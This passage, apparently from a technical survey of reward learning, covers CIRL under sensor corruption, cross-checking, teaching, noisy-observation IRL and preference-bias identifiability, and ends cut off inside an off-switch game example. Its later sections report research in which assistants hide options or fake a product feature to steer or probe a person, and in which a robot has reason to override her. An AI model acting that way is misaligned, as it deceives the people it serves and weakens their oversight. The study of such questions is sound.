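The proof of Theorem 19 relies on all correct readings of a state being identical, so that they form a majority. Correct comparisons made in different rooms can differ, because they compare different things. Now suppose the owner wants to be in exactly one of the five rooms, the robot doesn't know which, and the barrier is gone. From any other room, she walks towards the one she wants.

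| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants room 5 | right | right | right | right | stay |
| She wants room 4 | right | right | right | stay | left |
| The robot sees | right | right | right | stay | stay |

The last row can arise in two ways, each with only one corrupt room. She may want room 5, with a fault in room 4 that makes her seem to stand still there, or she may want room 4, with a fault in room 5 that has the same effect. Seeing her walk right in rooms 1 to 3 shows only that she wants a room further along. The robot therefore can't tell which room she wants, even though all five rooms provide evidence about room 5, well over the required 2q = 2.

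The same difficulty arises in ranking from pairwise comparisons. According to *Spectral Ranking using Seriation* (2014), no method can break the tie that results when the comparison between two neighbours in the ranking is corrupt. Every other item ranks above both neighbours or below both, so it can't help separate them. Similarly, *Spectral MLE* (2015) notes that if no chain of comparisons links two groups of items, there is no basis for ranking one group against the other.

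The counting argument does work if the robot applies it to actions instead of reward values. Suppose the robot knows what the owner would do in each room for each thing she might want, and suppose any two of these wishes would make her act differently in more than 2q rooms. Once the robot has watched her in every room, her real wish conflicts with at most q observations. Any other wish conflicts with more than q, because faults can hide at most q of the differences. If she could only want room 1 or room 5, her actions would differ in all five rooms, and the robot could tolerate two faults. If she could only want room 4 or room 5, her actions would differ in just two rooms, and the robot couldn't tolerate even one fault.

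This condition applies only in a simple case, where the list of possible wishes is complete, the owner acts predictably and the robot knows where every action leads. Everitt and colleagues list the general case among their open questions. They worked out the observation graph of their own CIRL example only informally, and they asked whether there is a general way to derive such a graph, or else a direct condition for CIRL comparable to their theorems. There appears to be no published answer.

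The closest results each cover only part of the problem. According to *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022), Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2020 under what conditions one can recover items' underlying scores even though some comparisons are completely compromised. That result is for fixed items, whereas the owner's step to the right reflects a comparison of everything she might do afterwards. The condition that Uesato and colleagues use preserves comparisons only if the error shifts the ratings of all options equally, but a camera that makes a dismissive wave look like beckoning reverses the comparison.

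Work on imperfect observation in IRL mostly concerns noise or missing data. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers cases where the observed actions differ from the ones the expert took. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) describes a learner that tries to get past a patrolling robot. The learner can't see the whole route, so it also listens to the patroller's movements. It treats the patroller's positions and actions as hidden and averages over what they might have been. This requires a model of how actions produce sounds, and the robot in the sunroom has no comparable model of its camera's fault.

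### What deliberate teaching adds

The owner can gain by teaching the robot what she wants, as in the office-supplies example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulated grid to test how much this helps. In the first half of each game, the human steered the robot while it watched. The robot then acted alone from a random starting position, using a standard IRL method to infer the reward.

The reward was a weighted sum of features, each measuring closeness to a fixed point on the map. The human knew the weights θ and the robot didn't. An expert human simply collected as much reward as possible. A teaching human chose the path τ that maximised

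φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward she collects on the way. The second penalises paths that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets how much this matters to her.

The researchers tested both kinds of human with 3 features and with 10, using 500 random sets of weights. They measured the robot's regret, the error in its estimated weights, and how far the behaviour implied by its estimate differed from that implied by the true reward. Teaching did better on all three (F > 962, p < 0.0001 for each). The advantage was very consistent, but these statistics don't measure its size. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. The teacher visited both good areas,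 and the robot's map of the reward was much more accurate.

Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be fairly good at her task but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching her. If it expects perfection, many different reward weights predict the same path, so she cannot show which ones are hers.

Malik and colleagues found a similar benefit in a simulated kitchen with three ingredients. When the human ignored the robot's need to learn, the pair failed to make the right dish up to half the time. When she taught and the robot expected to be taught, they always succeeded. In one case she wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, which share some ingredients. She starts with the tomatoes if she wants soup and waits a turn if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would be pointless if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that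 she doesn't want soup.

In a further test with four recipes, the human and robot succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human taught, even if she sometimes made mistakes. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was fully rational and about 40% if she wasn't. All these humans were simulated. A pilot study with real people, which the researchers call very preliminary, gave some evidence that people do teach a robot this way.

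Teaching also depends on both players knowing what each action signals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a human and an assistant who start without a common language and must learn one over many rounds, while every action also affects their payoff. No fast algorithm can guarantee that they will approach more than about 63% of the payoff of the best pair of policies, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal.

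### More information from the same viewpoint

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows how much a single action can convey. A person and a robot are building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each of them has one left to place. The person goes first. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Someone who wants A and ignores the robot puts her block at the side. Someone who wants B has no preference and puts it there half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, then after seeing a block at the side its probability is

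b′ = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, b′ is only 0.33. The robot still assigns B the higher probability, so it puts its block on top, which completes B. If the human puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes B. So when b is below one third, she can't get shape A whatever she does. The paper calls this limit on the robot's belief an inference ceiling.

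A robot that expects to be taught reasons one step further. Someone who wants B should put her block on top, because a slightly error-prone robot would then complete B more reliably. The robot infers that a block at the side must mean A. As the person's choices approach perfect rationality, the robot's belief in A approaches 1, however low it was at the start. Someone who wants B loses nothing by signalling it, since she can complete B either way. The paper proves that when every goal has its own signal that can be sent without loss, one round of this reasoning gives the pair an optimal strategy.

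All of this assumes the robot sees her action correctly. Suppose she wants B and puts her block on top, but a fault makes the robot see it at the side. A robot that doesn't expect teaching raises its belief in A from 0.2 to 0.33, while one that expects teaching becomes certain of A. In the kitchen, if the camera misses the tomatoes, the robot sees a person waiting and starts on a sandwich. Teaching puts more information into each observation, so a corrupt observation can mislead the robot further.

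Teaching can also add viewpoints. The teacher in the grid steered the robot through more of the map than the expert did, and a fault in one place would not have affected what the robot saw elsewhere. But she took the longer route to show it new things, and cross-checking needs evidence about the same thing from several places. In standard CIRL, repetition has no value once the robot is certain, because both players assume that it saw everything correctly. In the corridor, one step to the right from room 4 convinces such a robot that the human wants room 5, but that step alone can't establish this if one room may be corrupt.

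An owner who knew about the glare would have a reason to repeat her behavior in other rooms, since a better-informed robot gets more reward for both of them. The version of the game that Emmons and colleagues studied could represent this if someone described the fault in advance.

The teacher could also choose where each demonstration begins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe work by Cakmak and Lopes in which a teacher picks the starting states that leave the learner least uncertain. An owner could similarly choose starting rooms to show the robot what she does in all five. With the barrier in place this wouldn't help, because wherever she starts, only her behaviour in rooms 4 and 5 depends on what room 5 is worth.

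## How can a faulty sensor lead a CIRL agent to the wrong reward?

In the corridor with the barrier, the robot's views of the owner from rooms 4 and 5 conflicted, so it could at least tell that something was wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which a CIRL agent gets no such warning. It has two states and one misread action, and it is the only CIRL problem that their paper works through. (It is Example 21 in the long version and Example 20 in the conference version.)

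### Two explanations for the same action

A human and a robot are together in state 1 or state 2. At each step the robot can choose state 1, choose state 2 or wait. If it chooses a state, both are certain to be there at the next step. If it waits, the outcome depends on whether the human takes action 1 or action 2. In state 1, both actions leave them where they are. In state 2, action 1 takes them to state 1 with probability 1 − p, and action 2 does so with probability 0.5 − p.

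The robot doesn't know p, but it knows that p is either 0.5 or 0. The table gives the probabilities for state 2.

| Human's action in state 2 | p = 0.5: move to state 1 | p = 0.5: stay | p = 0: move to state 1 | p = 0: stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who prefers state 1 will therefore take action 1, and someone who prefers state 2 will take action 2, whatever p is.

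The robot waits in state 2 many times, returning whenever the pair leave. Each time, it sees the human take action 2, and about half the time the pair then move to state 1. The robot has two explanations for this.

| | Faulty camera | Working camera |
|---|---|---|
| Value of p | 0.5 | 0 |
| State the human prefers | State 1 | State 2 |
| What she does in state 2 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
| What the robot sees | Action 2 | Action 2 |
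| Chance of moving to state 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot sees the same thing whether the camera is faulty and the human is trying to leave state 2, succeeding half the time, or the camera works and she is trying to stay, failing half the time. (The paper's text describes this move as going from state 1 to state 2, but the transition diagram in Everitt and colleagues' conference version fits only a move from 2 to 1.) The numbering of her actions doesn't matter, as long as the faulty camera shows the one she isn't taking.

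### Why more watching doesn't help

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that the camera is faulty. Both explanations give a probability of 0.5 to moving and 0.5 to staying, so any particular record of n waits has probability 0.5ⁿ under each. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in the fault after n waits is

(0.1 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ) = 0.1

and it stays at 0.1 however long the robot watches.

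Suppose the state the human prefers gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. The robot then expects 0.9 per step in state 2 and 0.1 in state 1, so it settles in state 2. If the camera is faulty, the robot gets no reward there, while a robot that knew the truth would get 1 per step in state 1. Over 100 steps its regret is 100, the maximum for any policy. This is wireheading, even though the robot had no incentive to corrupt its evidence.

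A robot that was more suspicious of its camera could still settle in the wrong state, as with the two houses in the No Free Lunch theorem. If its prior probability of a fault were above 0.5, it would settle in state 1, and it would lose just as much if the camera worked.

Theorem 19 doesn't apply here, because a majority vote with one possible fault needs at least three viewpoints and the robot has only one, in state 2 itself. A guarantee that state 1 is safe wouldn't help either, because both explanations already assume that the camera works there. The human also can't change anything in state 1, so her actions there don't depend on which state she prefers.

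The human's action in state 1 doesn't reveal which state she prefers if she considers only the direct effects of her actions, because both actions are equally good for her there. But she could use them as a signal, taking action 1 if she prefers state 1 and action 2 if she prefers state 2. A robot that expected this signal would learn her preference from the one state where its camera certainly works. Everitt and colleagues leave this possibility out, so their example applies to a human who doesn't teach in this way, or to a robot that doesn't expect her to.

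### If the robot knew p

What happens after the human acts gives the robot a second piece of evidence about her action. If the robot knew what effects her actions had, it could check the camera's reading against what happened.

Suppose the robot knew that p was 0.5. Action 2 then never leads to state 1. If the robot sees action 2 and the pair move to state 1, she must have taken action 1, so the camera is faulty. That move raises the robot's belief in the fault from 0.1 to 1. If the camera is faulty, the move takes two waits on average, and the chance of ten waits without one is about 1 in 1,000. If the pair haven't moved after five waits, the belief has fallen below 0.004.

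If the human prefers state 2 and p is 0.5, her action always keeps them there, so the robot loses nothing by waiting in this test.

Knowing that p was 0 would also help the robot, though less quickly. If the camera were faulty, the human would really be taking action 1, which always works, so a single wait without a move would prove the camera sound. Each wait has an even chance of producing no move if the camera is sound, so if the pair moved ten times out of ten, the robot's belief in a fault would rise from 0.1 to 0.99.

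The example therefore requires both a faulty camera and a robot that is unsure what the human's actions do. The robot's uncertainty must match the fault, so that the result of her real action looks like a plausible result of the action the camera shows.

### How contrived the example is

The two explanations in the example agree only when the chance of a move, after the robot sees action 2, is exactly 0.5. Since probabilities can't be negative, p has to lie between 0 and 0.5. The chance of a move is therefore at most 0.5 if the camera works, where it equals 0.5 − p, and at least 0.5 if the camera is faulty, where it equals 1 − p.

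Suppose the robot considered every possible value of p, and the truth was a faulty camera with p = 0.3. The pair would move about 70% of the time, which would be unlikely with a working camera, whatever the value of p. After 100 waits and 70 moves, the true explanation would fit the record about 3,700 times as well as the best alternative. That would easily outweigh a prior of 0.1.

The problem depends on special values here because a single unknown number controls both actions. It no longer does if the robot has to learn separately how well each action works. Suppose action 1 leads to state 1 with probability x and action 2 does so with some smaller probability y, both unknown. A move rate of 70% could then mean a working camera and y = 0.7, or a faulty one and x = 0.7. If the robot initially considers all pairs with y below x equally likely, its belief in the fault will rise from 0.1 to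 about 0.21, because high rates are more typical of action 1. The belief will stay near 0.21 however many more waits follow.

In other cases, the human's action has no result that the robot can check. When the owner in the sunroom waves the robot away, her gesture doesn't move anything. If the robot sees her beckon instead, nothing that follows will contradict what it saw, so the fault can mislead the robot even if it knows exactly what her actions do. Such faults are realistic, since small changes that wouldn't look odd to a person can make a neural network misread an image.

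An RL agent is still easier to trap, because one state with an inflated reading is enough. To trap a CIRL agent, the fault has to distort its observations of human behaviour that it can't check from elsewhere, and any visible results of the human's actions have to fit those distorted observations. This supports Everitt and colleagues' suggestion that CIRL may be less vulnerable, but they don't estimate how often such conditions occur. Those conditions seem most likely where the human communicates by gestures and the robot sees them in only one place.

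### Options that the human lacks

One objection to the example is that the robot can do things that the human can't. She can't get from state 1 to state 2, so her behavior in state 1 reveals nothing about state 2, but the robot can go there at any time. If the robot had only her options, its false belief about state 2 might do no harm.

A robot that always waited would do well if the camera was faulty. The human would get the pair out of state 2 after two steps on average, and they would then stay in state 1, where she wants to be. But if the camera worked and she preferred state 2, she would soon leave it by accident and could never return. The robot would fail her in the case it considers more likely. Its extra options are useful to her, so removing them can leave her worse off.

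The trap can also occur when the robot can't choose to enter state 2, as long as it can keep the pair there. Suppose nobody can choose to go from state 1 to state 2, but the pair drift there by chance on 10% of steps. If the camera is faulty and the robot always waits, they leave state 2 on half the steps they spend there, so they spend about 83% of their time in state 1. A robot that knew the truth would leave state 2 at once and raise this to 91%. The mistaken robot keeps the pair in state 2 from the first time they drift there, and it earns nothing afterwards.

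Another objection is that the camera fault is unnecessary, because an irrational human would cause the same mistake. She might prefer state 1 but take action 2 in state 2 because of a drug or propaganda. Or a programmer might replace her in state 2 with a program that always takes action 2, and the robot might not know the difference. The same model can describe these cases, but checking the results no longer reveals the mistake, even if the robot knows p. She really takes action 2, so the results will match the action the robot sees. The example uses a sensor fault to show that a CIRL agent can go wrong even when the human acts perfectly rationally.

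### Clusters of corrupt states

A cautious robot might refuse to trust any conclusion about a state until it had evidence from several states. This would help in the two-state example, at least by showing the robot that its evidence comes from only one state. But the robot could still be misled if we replaced state 2 with a cluster of states whose false evidence agrees.

Suppose three rooms open off the hall and share a glass roof. In each of them, glare makes the owner appear to walk further in when she is heading for the hall. She can't get into these rooms from the hall, so the robot learns nothing about them from her behaviour there. The robot's observations from all three rooms agree. If its designers have told it that at most one room is corrupt, it will wrongly become certain that she wants to be in these rooms.

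Setting q to 3 would correct the assumption, but a majority vote would then need seven viewpoints, at least four of them outside the three rooms, and the robot has none there. A large enough cluster of such rooms can produce however many agreeing views the designers require.

The number of views matters less than whether their faults have separate causes. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the owner wants to be in these rooms or in the hall, and gives each room a 10% chance of having the fault. If the faults are independent, all three rooms have one only once in 1,000 cases. After three agreeing views, the robot's probability that she really wants to be in the hall is

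0.001 / (0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.1%

If one cause affects all three rooms together, the probability is

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

which is what it would have been after a single view. A robot that wrongly assumes independence will therefore be far too confident.

Clusters of sensor errors are a particular danger for CIRL. The agent often learns about a room from what a person does near it, and rooms close together are more likely to share the conditions that cause errors, such as the light, dirt on the lens or an unusual background.

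### Learning from noisy views of the demonstrator

Research on IRL often deals with imperfect observations of the demonstrator. Treating noisy data as exact can give wrong answers. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) discusses a standard method that looks for the costs under which the recorded behaviour is closest to optimal. On noisy data, the method's estimates are inconsistent, meaning they need not approach the true costs even as the data grows.

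The usual remedy is an observation model, which gives the probability of each thing the learner might see, depending on what the demonstrator really did. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, apply one to whole sequences of behaviour. For each candidate reward θ, they add up the probabilities of all the paths that the demonstrator might have taken:

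P(observations | θ) = Σ over paths of Π O(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This leaves out a factor for the starting state. O is the observation model, π gives the probability that someone with reward θ would take each action, and T gives the probability of each state the action could lead to. If something blocks the view for a moment, the method sums over everything the learner might have seen then.

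The factor T lets this method use the check described above. Suppose the robot in the two-state example knew that p was 0.5, and saw action 2 and then a move to state 1. Every path in which the human really took action 2 would have probability zero, so only paths with action 1 would remain. The robot would correct the camera's error, provided its observation model allowed for one. But the method assumes that the learner knows T, and the robot in the example does not.

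Suresh and Doshi first tested the method on a simulated fugitive crossing a grid of 16 squares while a drone watched from above. When the fugitive was on the goal square, the drone's sensors placed it on a neighbouring square 30% of the time. This error depends on location, as sensory corruption does, but the drone knows where it occurs and how often. They also tried error rates from 20% to 45%, and separately hid between 10% and 40% of the route. The learned behaviour got worse as the error rate or the hidden share of the route increased, but less than with an older method.

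A robot arm then learned to sort onions from 12 recordings of a person sorting them. The vision system was wrong about 30% of the time, partly because changing light made it confuse good and blemished onions, and people walking past sometimes blocked the camera. Afterwards the arm sorted 50 imitation onions with each method.

| Method | Blemished, in bin | Good, in bin | Good, left out | Blemished, left out | Precision | Recall |
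|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Doshi's | 23 | 2 | 18 | 7 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Older method | 16 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Precision is the share of onions in the bin that were blemished, and recall is the share of blemished onions that reached the bin. The arm sorted 41 of the 50 onions correctly with the new method and 31 with the older one. Both methods had the same observation model, so the comparison shows which method used the model better but doesn't measure how much the model helped the arm.

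The same is true of the physical tests by Shahryari and Doshi, whose robot had to slip past a patrolling robot that it could mostly only hear. Sound weakens with the square of the distance, so the robot could estimate the patroller's position from the loudness and its direction of movement from changes in loudness. Their method starts with a guess at the patroller's reward and uses it to judge which routes are likely, given the sounds. It then revises the guess to fit those routes, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles. A simpler method used the same observation model but kept only the best match for each moment, ignoring what came before. In ten runs each, with a limit of 30 minutes, the full method succeeded seven times, the simpler one four times, and setting off at a random moment once. With so few runs, the difference between seven and four could easily be chance.

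### When a noise model helps

An observation model works well when errors vary from one look to the next and the learner knows how common they are. Suppose the camera in state 2 misreads 30% of looks, independently, and the robot knows this. The human takes the same action every time, and in 20 looks the robot sees action 2 fourteen times and action 1 six times. This record is (0.7/0.3)⁸, or about 880, times as likely if she is taking action 2 as if she is taking action 1. More looks will usually make the answer clearer.

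If the robot doesn't know the error rate, the record is as ambiguous as in the tea and coffee example, because a camera that is wrong 70% of the time would produce the same record if the human took action 1. The robot needs to know at least that the camera is right more often than wrong in that state.

The greater danger is that the robot treats a systematic fault as random noise, because each repetition of the same error then makes it more confident. Suppose the robot still assumes independent errors at a rate of 30%, but the camera in state 2 shows action 2 whatever the human does. After 20 looks, all showing action 2, the robot puts the odds that the human is taking action 2 at (0.7/0.3)²⁰, or about 23 million to one. In the original example, where the robot allowed for a permanent fault, its belief stayed at 0.1.

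A careful robot could notice that the views are more uniform than its noise model predicts. At an error rate of 30%, 20 correct readings in a row should occur less than once in 1,000 attempts. Such a streak would show that the noise model was wrong, but not whether the camera was perfect or useless, because both would produce the same 20 views.

Real errors may fall between these extremes. Suresh and Doshi assume that observations are independent given what the person is doing, yet they name changing light as one cause of error. If a shadow lies across one part of the conveyor all afternoon, the camera may misread every onion there. An average error rate of 30% would not show whether the camera is occasionally wrong everywhere or always wrong in a few places.

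To measure their error rate, the researchers needed some way of finding out what the camera should have seen. A robot that has only its own camera in state 2 can't do this, but it might look for signs of trouble in the behaviour itself. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar for records that may leave out information the decision-maker had, such as a doctor's observations of a patient. They look for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the decisions appear optimal. A large change suggests that the record is incomplete. They tested the method on navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care data. This approach would reveal nothing wrong in the two-state example, because action 2 is already the best choice for someone who prefers state 2, so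 no change is needed.

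## What if the human is the unreliable part, and not the sensor?

In the two-state example, the human acted rationally and the camera misreported her. The camera may also work perfectly while the human does something that doesn't serve her wishes. Whether cross-checking can correct this depends on how many states the mistake affects.

### Errors in one room and errors everywhere

Suppose that room 5 is worth 1 to the owner in the five-room corridor without the barrier. A television in room 4 distracts her, so she stays there when she would be happier next door. The robot sees her walk right in rooms 1 to 3 and stay in rooms 4 and 5. This behaviour would be wrong in four rooms if room 5 were worth 0, but only in room 4 if it is worth 1. A robot that allows for one corrupt state therefore correctly infers that room 5 is worth 1, whether the error in room 4 comes from the television or from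 glare on the lens.

Now suppose that a tonic she drinks in room 5 is slowly making her ill, so the room is worth 0. She wants to be healthy but believes the tonic helps, so she walks right from every other room and stays in room 5. Room 5 appears to be worth 1 from all five viewpoints, so the majority vote gives the wrong value. Raising q would require more viewpoints, and her false belief would affect those too.

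### Separating preferences from irrationality

A robot that can't correct a widespread error by majority vote might try to learn the person's errors along with her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. A pair (p, R) explains her policy π if p(R) = π. The robot in their model already knows what she would do in every state, which is all of π, so it would learn nothing more by watching her for longer.

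Suppose the owner can go to the kitchen or the sunroom and always chooses the kitchen. At least three pairs explain this.

| Planner | Kitchen's reward | Sunroom's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the better room | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses the worse room | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses the kitchen whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

The planner in the last row would fit any other reward equally well, so her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann treat her policy as a corrupted version of the ideal one, so the No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues also applies here. New environments can remove much of the ambiguity about a perfectly rational human's reward, but not about hers, because a suitable planner can explain her behaviour in those environments too.

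The robot can't identify her wishes just by preferring the simplest explanation of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair of planner p and reward function R. Running p on R gives π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. But a planner that ignores its input and returns π needs hardly any more code than π. The same is true of a reward function that gives 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, combined with a planner that takes the best immediate reward. These useless explanations are therefore among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish her wishes from their opposite.

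The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to record the strength of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last step and give informal arguments for it. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair has the shortest program.

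Other people have suggested different measures of simplicity, such as counting a program's running time or requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Counting running time doesn't exclude the planner that returns the human's policy π, because that planner runs about as fast as π. Requiring similar complexity does exclude it, but still allows explanations that divide the same useless content between the planner and the reward.

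People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. A robot would need some of these assumptions too.

Examining how the human reaches a decision may also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a poker hand that only four tens can beat, and Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he holds them. A program for the first Alice would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was high, while a program for the second would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and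 call if it was low. Reading the program would show which Alice it described if we knew what its variables stood for, but the variables in a human brain aren't labelled.

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of many similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, according to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

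### How much a wrong model of the human matters

If the robot has to assume a model of the human, that model will be partly wrong. Hong and colleagues study how much this error distorts the inferred reward. Their learner chooses the reward parameter θ̃ that makes the recorded actions most probable under an assumed policy π̃, while the person follows π*. They measure the difference between the policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π*/π̃) over the person's actions. It is 0 if the policies agree, and about 4.6 if the person always takes an action that has a 1% probability under π̃.

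Their first result is pessimistic. When actions can vary continuously, then for any recorded data there could be a human who differs arbitrarily little from the model, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in θ̃ exceeds half the largest possible value. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ measures how much she prefers high numbers. She behaves as the model predicts, except that when θ is almost 0 she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the data consist of her picking 1, the robot infers that θ is about 1 when it is about 0, an error that covers the whole range. Hong and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, because her bias falls exactly on the recorded action and the interval is so narrow that she would seldom choose from it.

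Their second result limits the expected error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π*, π̃)]

The average on the right is over the states the person visits, and c depends on how sharply the probabilities of her actions respond to θ. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error. The result requires, roughly, that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes attractive again. This is plausible for someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla. It can fail even in a grid of nine squares, where going up may be best when θ is low or high but not in between.

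Since the divergence is an average over states, an error in one room is weighted by the share of time she spends there. If the divergence is 2 in a room where she spends 5% of her time and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.1. If it is 2 in every room, the average is 2, and the limit on the squared error is 20 times as high.

Short-sightedness is one of these widespread errors. In the gridworlds that Hong and colleagues used, a person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 per step or go on to a goal worth 3 per step. Suppose the goal is five steps further and nothing goes wrong on the way. Someone with a discount factor of 0.98 does better to go on, because 3 × 0.98⁵ is about 2.7. Someone with a discount factor of 0.7 stops at the waypoint, because 3 × 0.7⁵ is only about 0.5. A robot that assumes her discount factor is 0.98 will conclude that the goal is worth less than about 1.1 per step to her. It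 will repeat this mistake whenever it sees her make a similar choice.

Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence that short-sightedness can cause:

2|A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and actual discount factors. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.95, the limit is 900. A divergence of 4.6 already describes a very bad model, so although the formula shows that small biases have limited effects, it doesn't usefully predict the size of those effects.

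In experiments with gridworlds and a game where the player lands a spacecraft, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence between the robot's assumed model of the human and the human's actual behavior. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game. Most didn't allow enough for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained one program to imitate all ten, then moved the robot's assumed model step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. The robot's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved as the model became more accurate, with no sudden large errors. The result may not hold for each individual, because the test used a composite of ten people.

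Knowing what kind of mistakes a person makes can matter more than whether she makes them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared a robot that knew the person's type of irrationality with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption made the inferred reward far less accurate than the irrationality itself did.

### When an assistant limits what the human sees

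A rational person can also choose badly because she lacks information, and a robot meant to help her may be why she lacks it. Emmons and colleagues say a robot interferes with her observations if it could have given her more information while having the same effect on the world and earning the same immediate reward. They find three reasons a robot that shares her goals might do this.

The assistant may know something it can't tell the human. In one example, she has to install one of ten versions of a program. Only the assistant knows which versions are incompatible with her other software, and all it can do is hide versions from the list. It therefore hides the incompatible ones, and she picks from the rest. The assistant would not have this reason to hide versions if it had no private information or could send her messages freely. Emmons and colleagues doubt that messages will always solve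 the problem in practice, since reading them takes time and she may misunderstand them.

Whether hiding the versions deprives her of information also depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it hides exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy, the person and the assistant can always do as well as possible without it. They don't call interference deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can keep her beliefs accurate on average, though interference may leave her less certain.

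The assistant may also want to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing a computer for a job. She cares a great deal whether it has powerful graphics chips and very little about the brand of its main processor, but the assistant doesn't know which type she prefers. Neither of the two computers she can choose from has graphics chips. If the assistant makes one of them look as though it does, her choice reveals the preference that matters for later jobs, with little harm to the current one. The assistant doesn't need to do this if she can tell it what she wants, or if they have agreed to treat her choice between the real options as a signal. A channel that carries messages only from the assistant to her doesn't remove the need.

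This example also shows why a robot has to know what a person believed her options were. A second robot that knew the real options but did not know about the false display would interpret her choice as a preference between two brands.

The third reason is human error. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better, leaving that setting with an expected value of 4. The person is noisily rational with β = 1, as in the earlier kitchen example, so she makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With the summary, she chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1 and nearly always when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86.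 The assistant should therefore show her the summary.

A perfectly rational person would earn 4 with either page. But more irrationality doesn't always strengthen the case for hiding information. At β = 0.1 she would earn 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, because knowing 7 is at stake makes her choose more accurately. Still, Emmons and colleagues prove that for every level of noise there is some game in which the best assistant interferes.

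The experiment measures the loss caused by interference. A simulated person chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. She sees the first number, and the assistant sees the second for some of the products. Before she chooses, the assistant may hide up to four products. The experiment included 30,000 simulated rounds for each setting.

When the assistant knew two of its five numbers and the human chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. A short calculation gives an average value of about 1.21 in this case, compared with 1 if it hid nothing. A person who always picked the highest number she could see would average 1.33 with nothing hidden, but still only 1.21 with four products hidden. Hiding many products therefore became a worse strategy as she became more rational. When the assistant had no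 private information, every hidden product lowered the average. The more it knew, the more products it did best to hide.

### When human and robot see different things

If the human is irrational or badly informed, a robot can have a reason to override her. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot would gain by replacing an irrational person's policy with the best one for her own reward function, if it could. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a robot can have a reason to override the human even if she is perfectly rational.

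In the original off-switch game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the robot off. If she is rational and knows everything the robot knows, waiting is always at least as good as acting. Garber and colleagues give each of them private information. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

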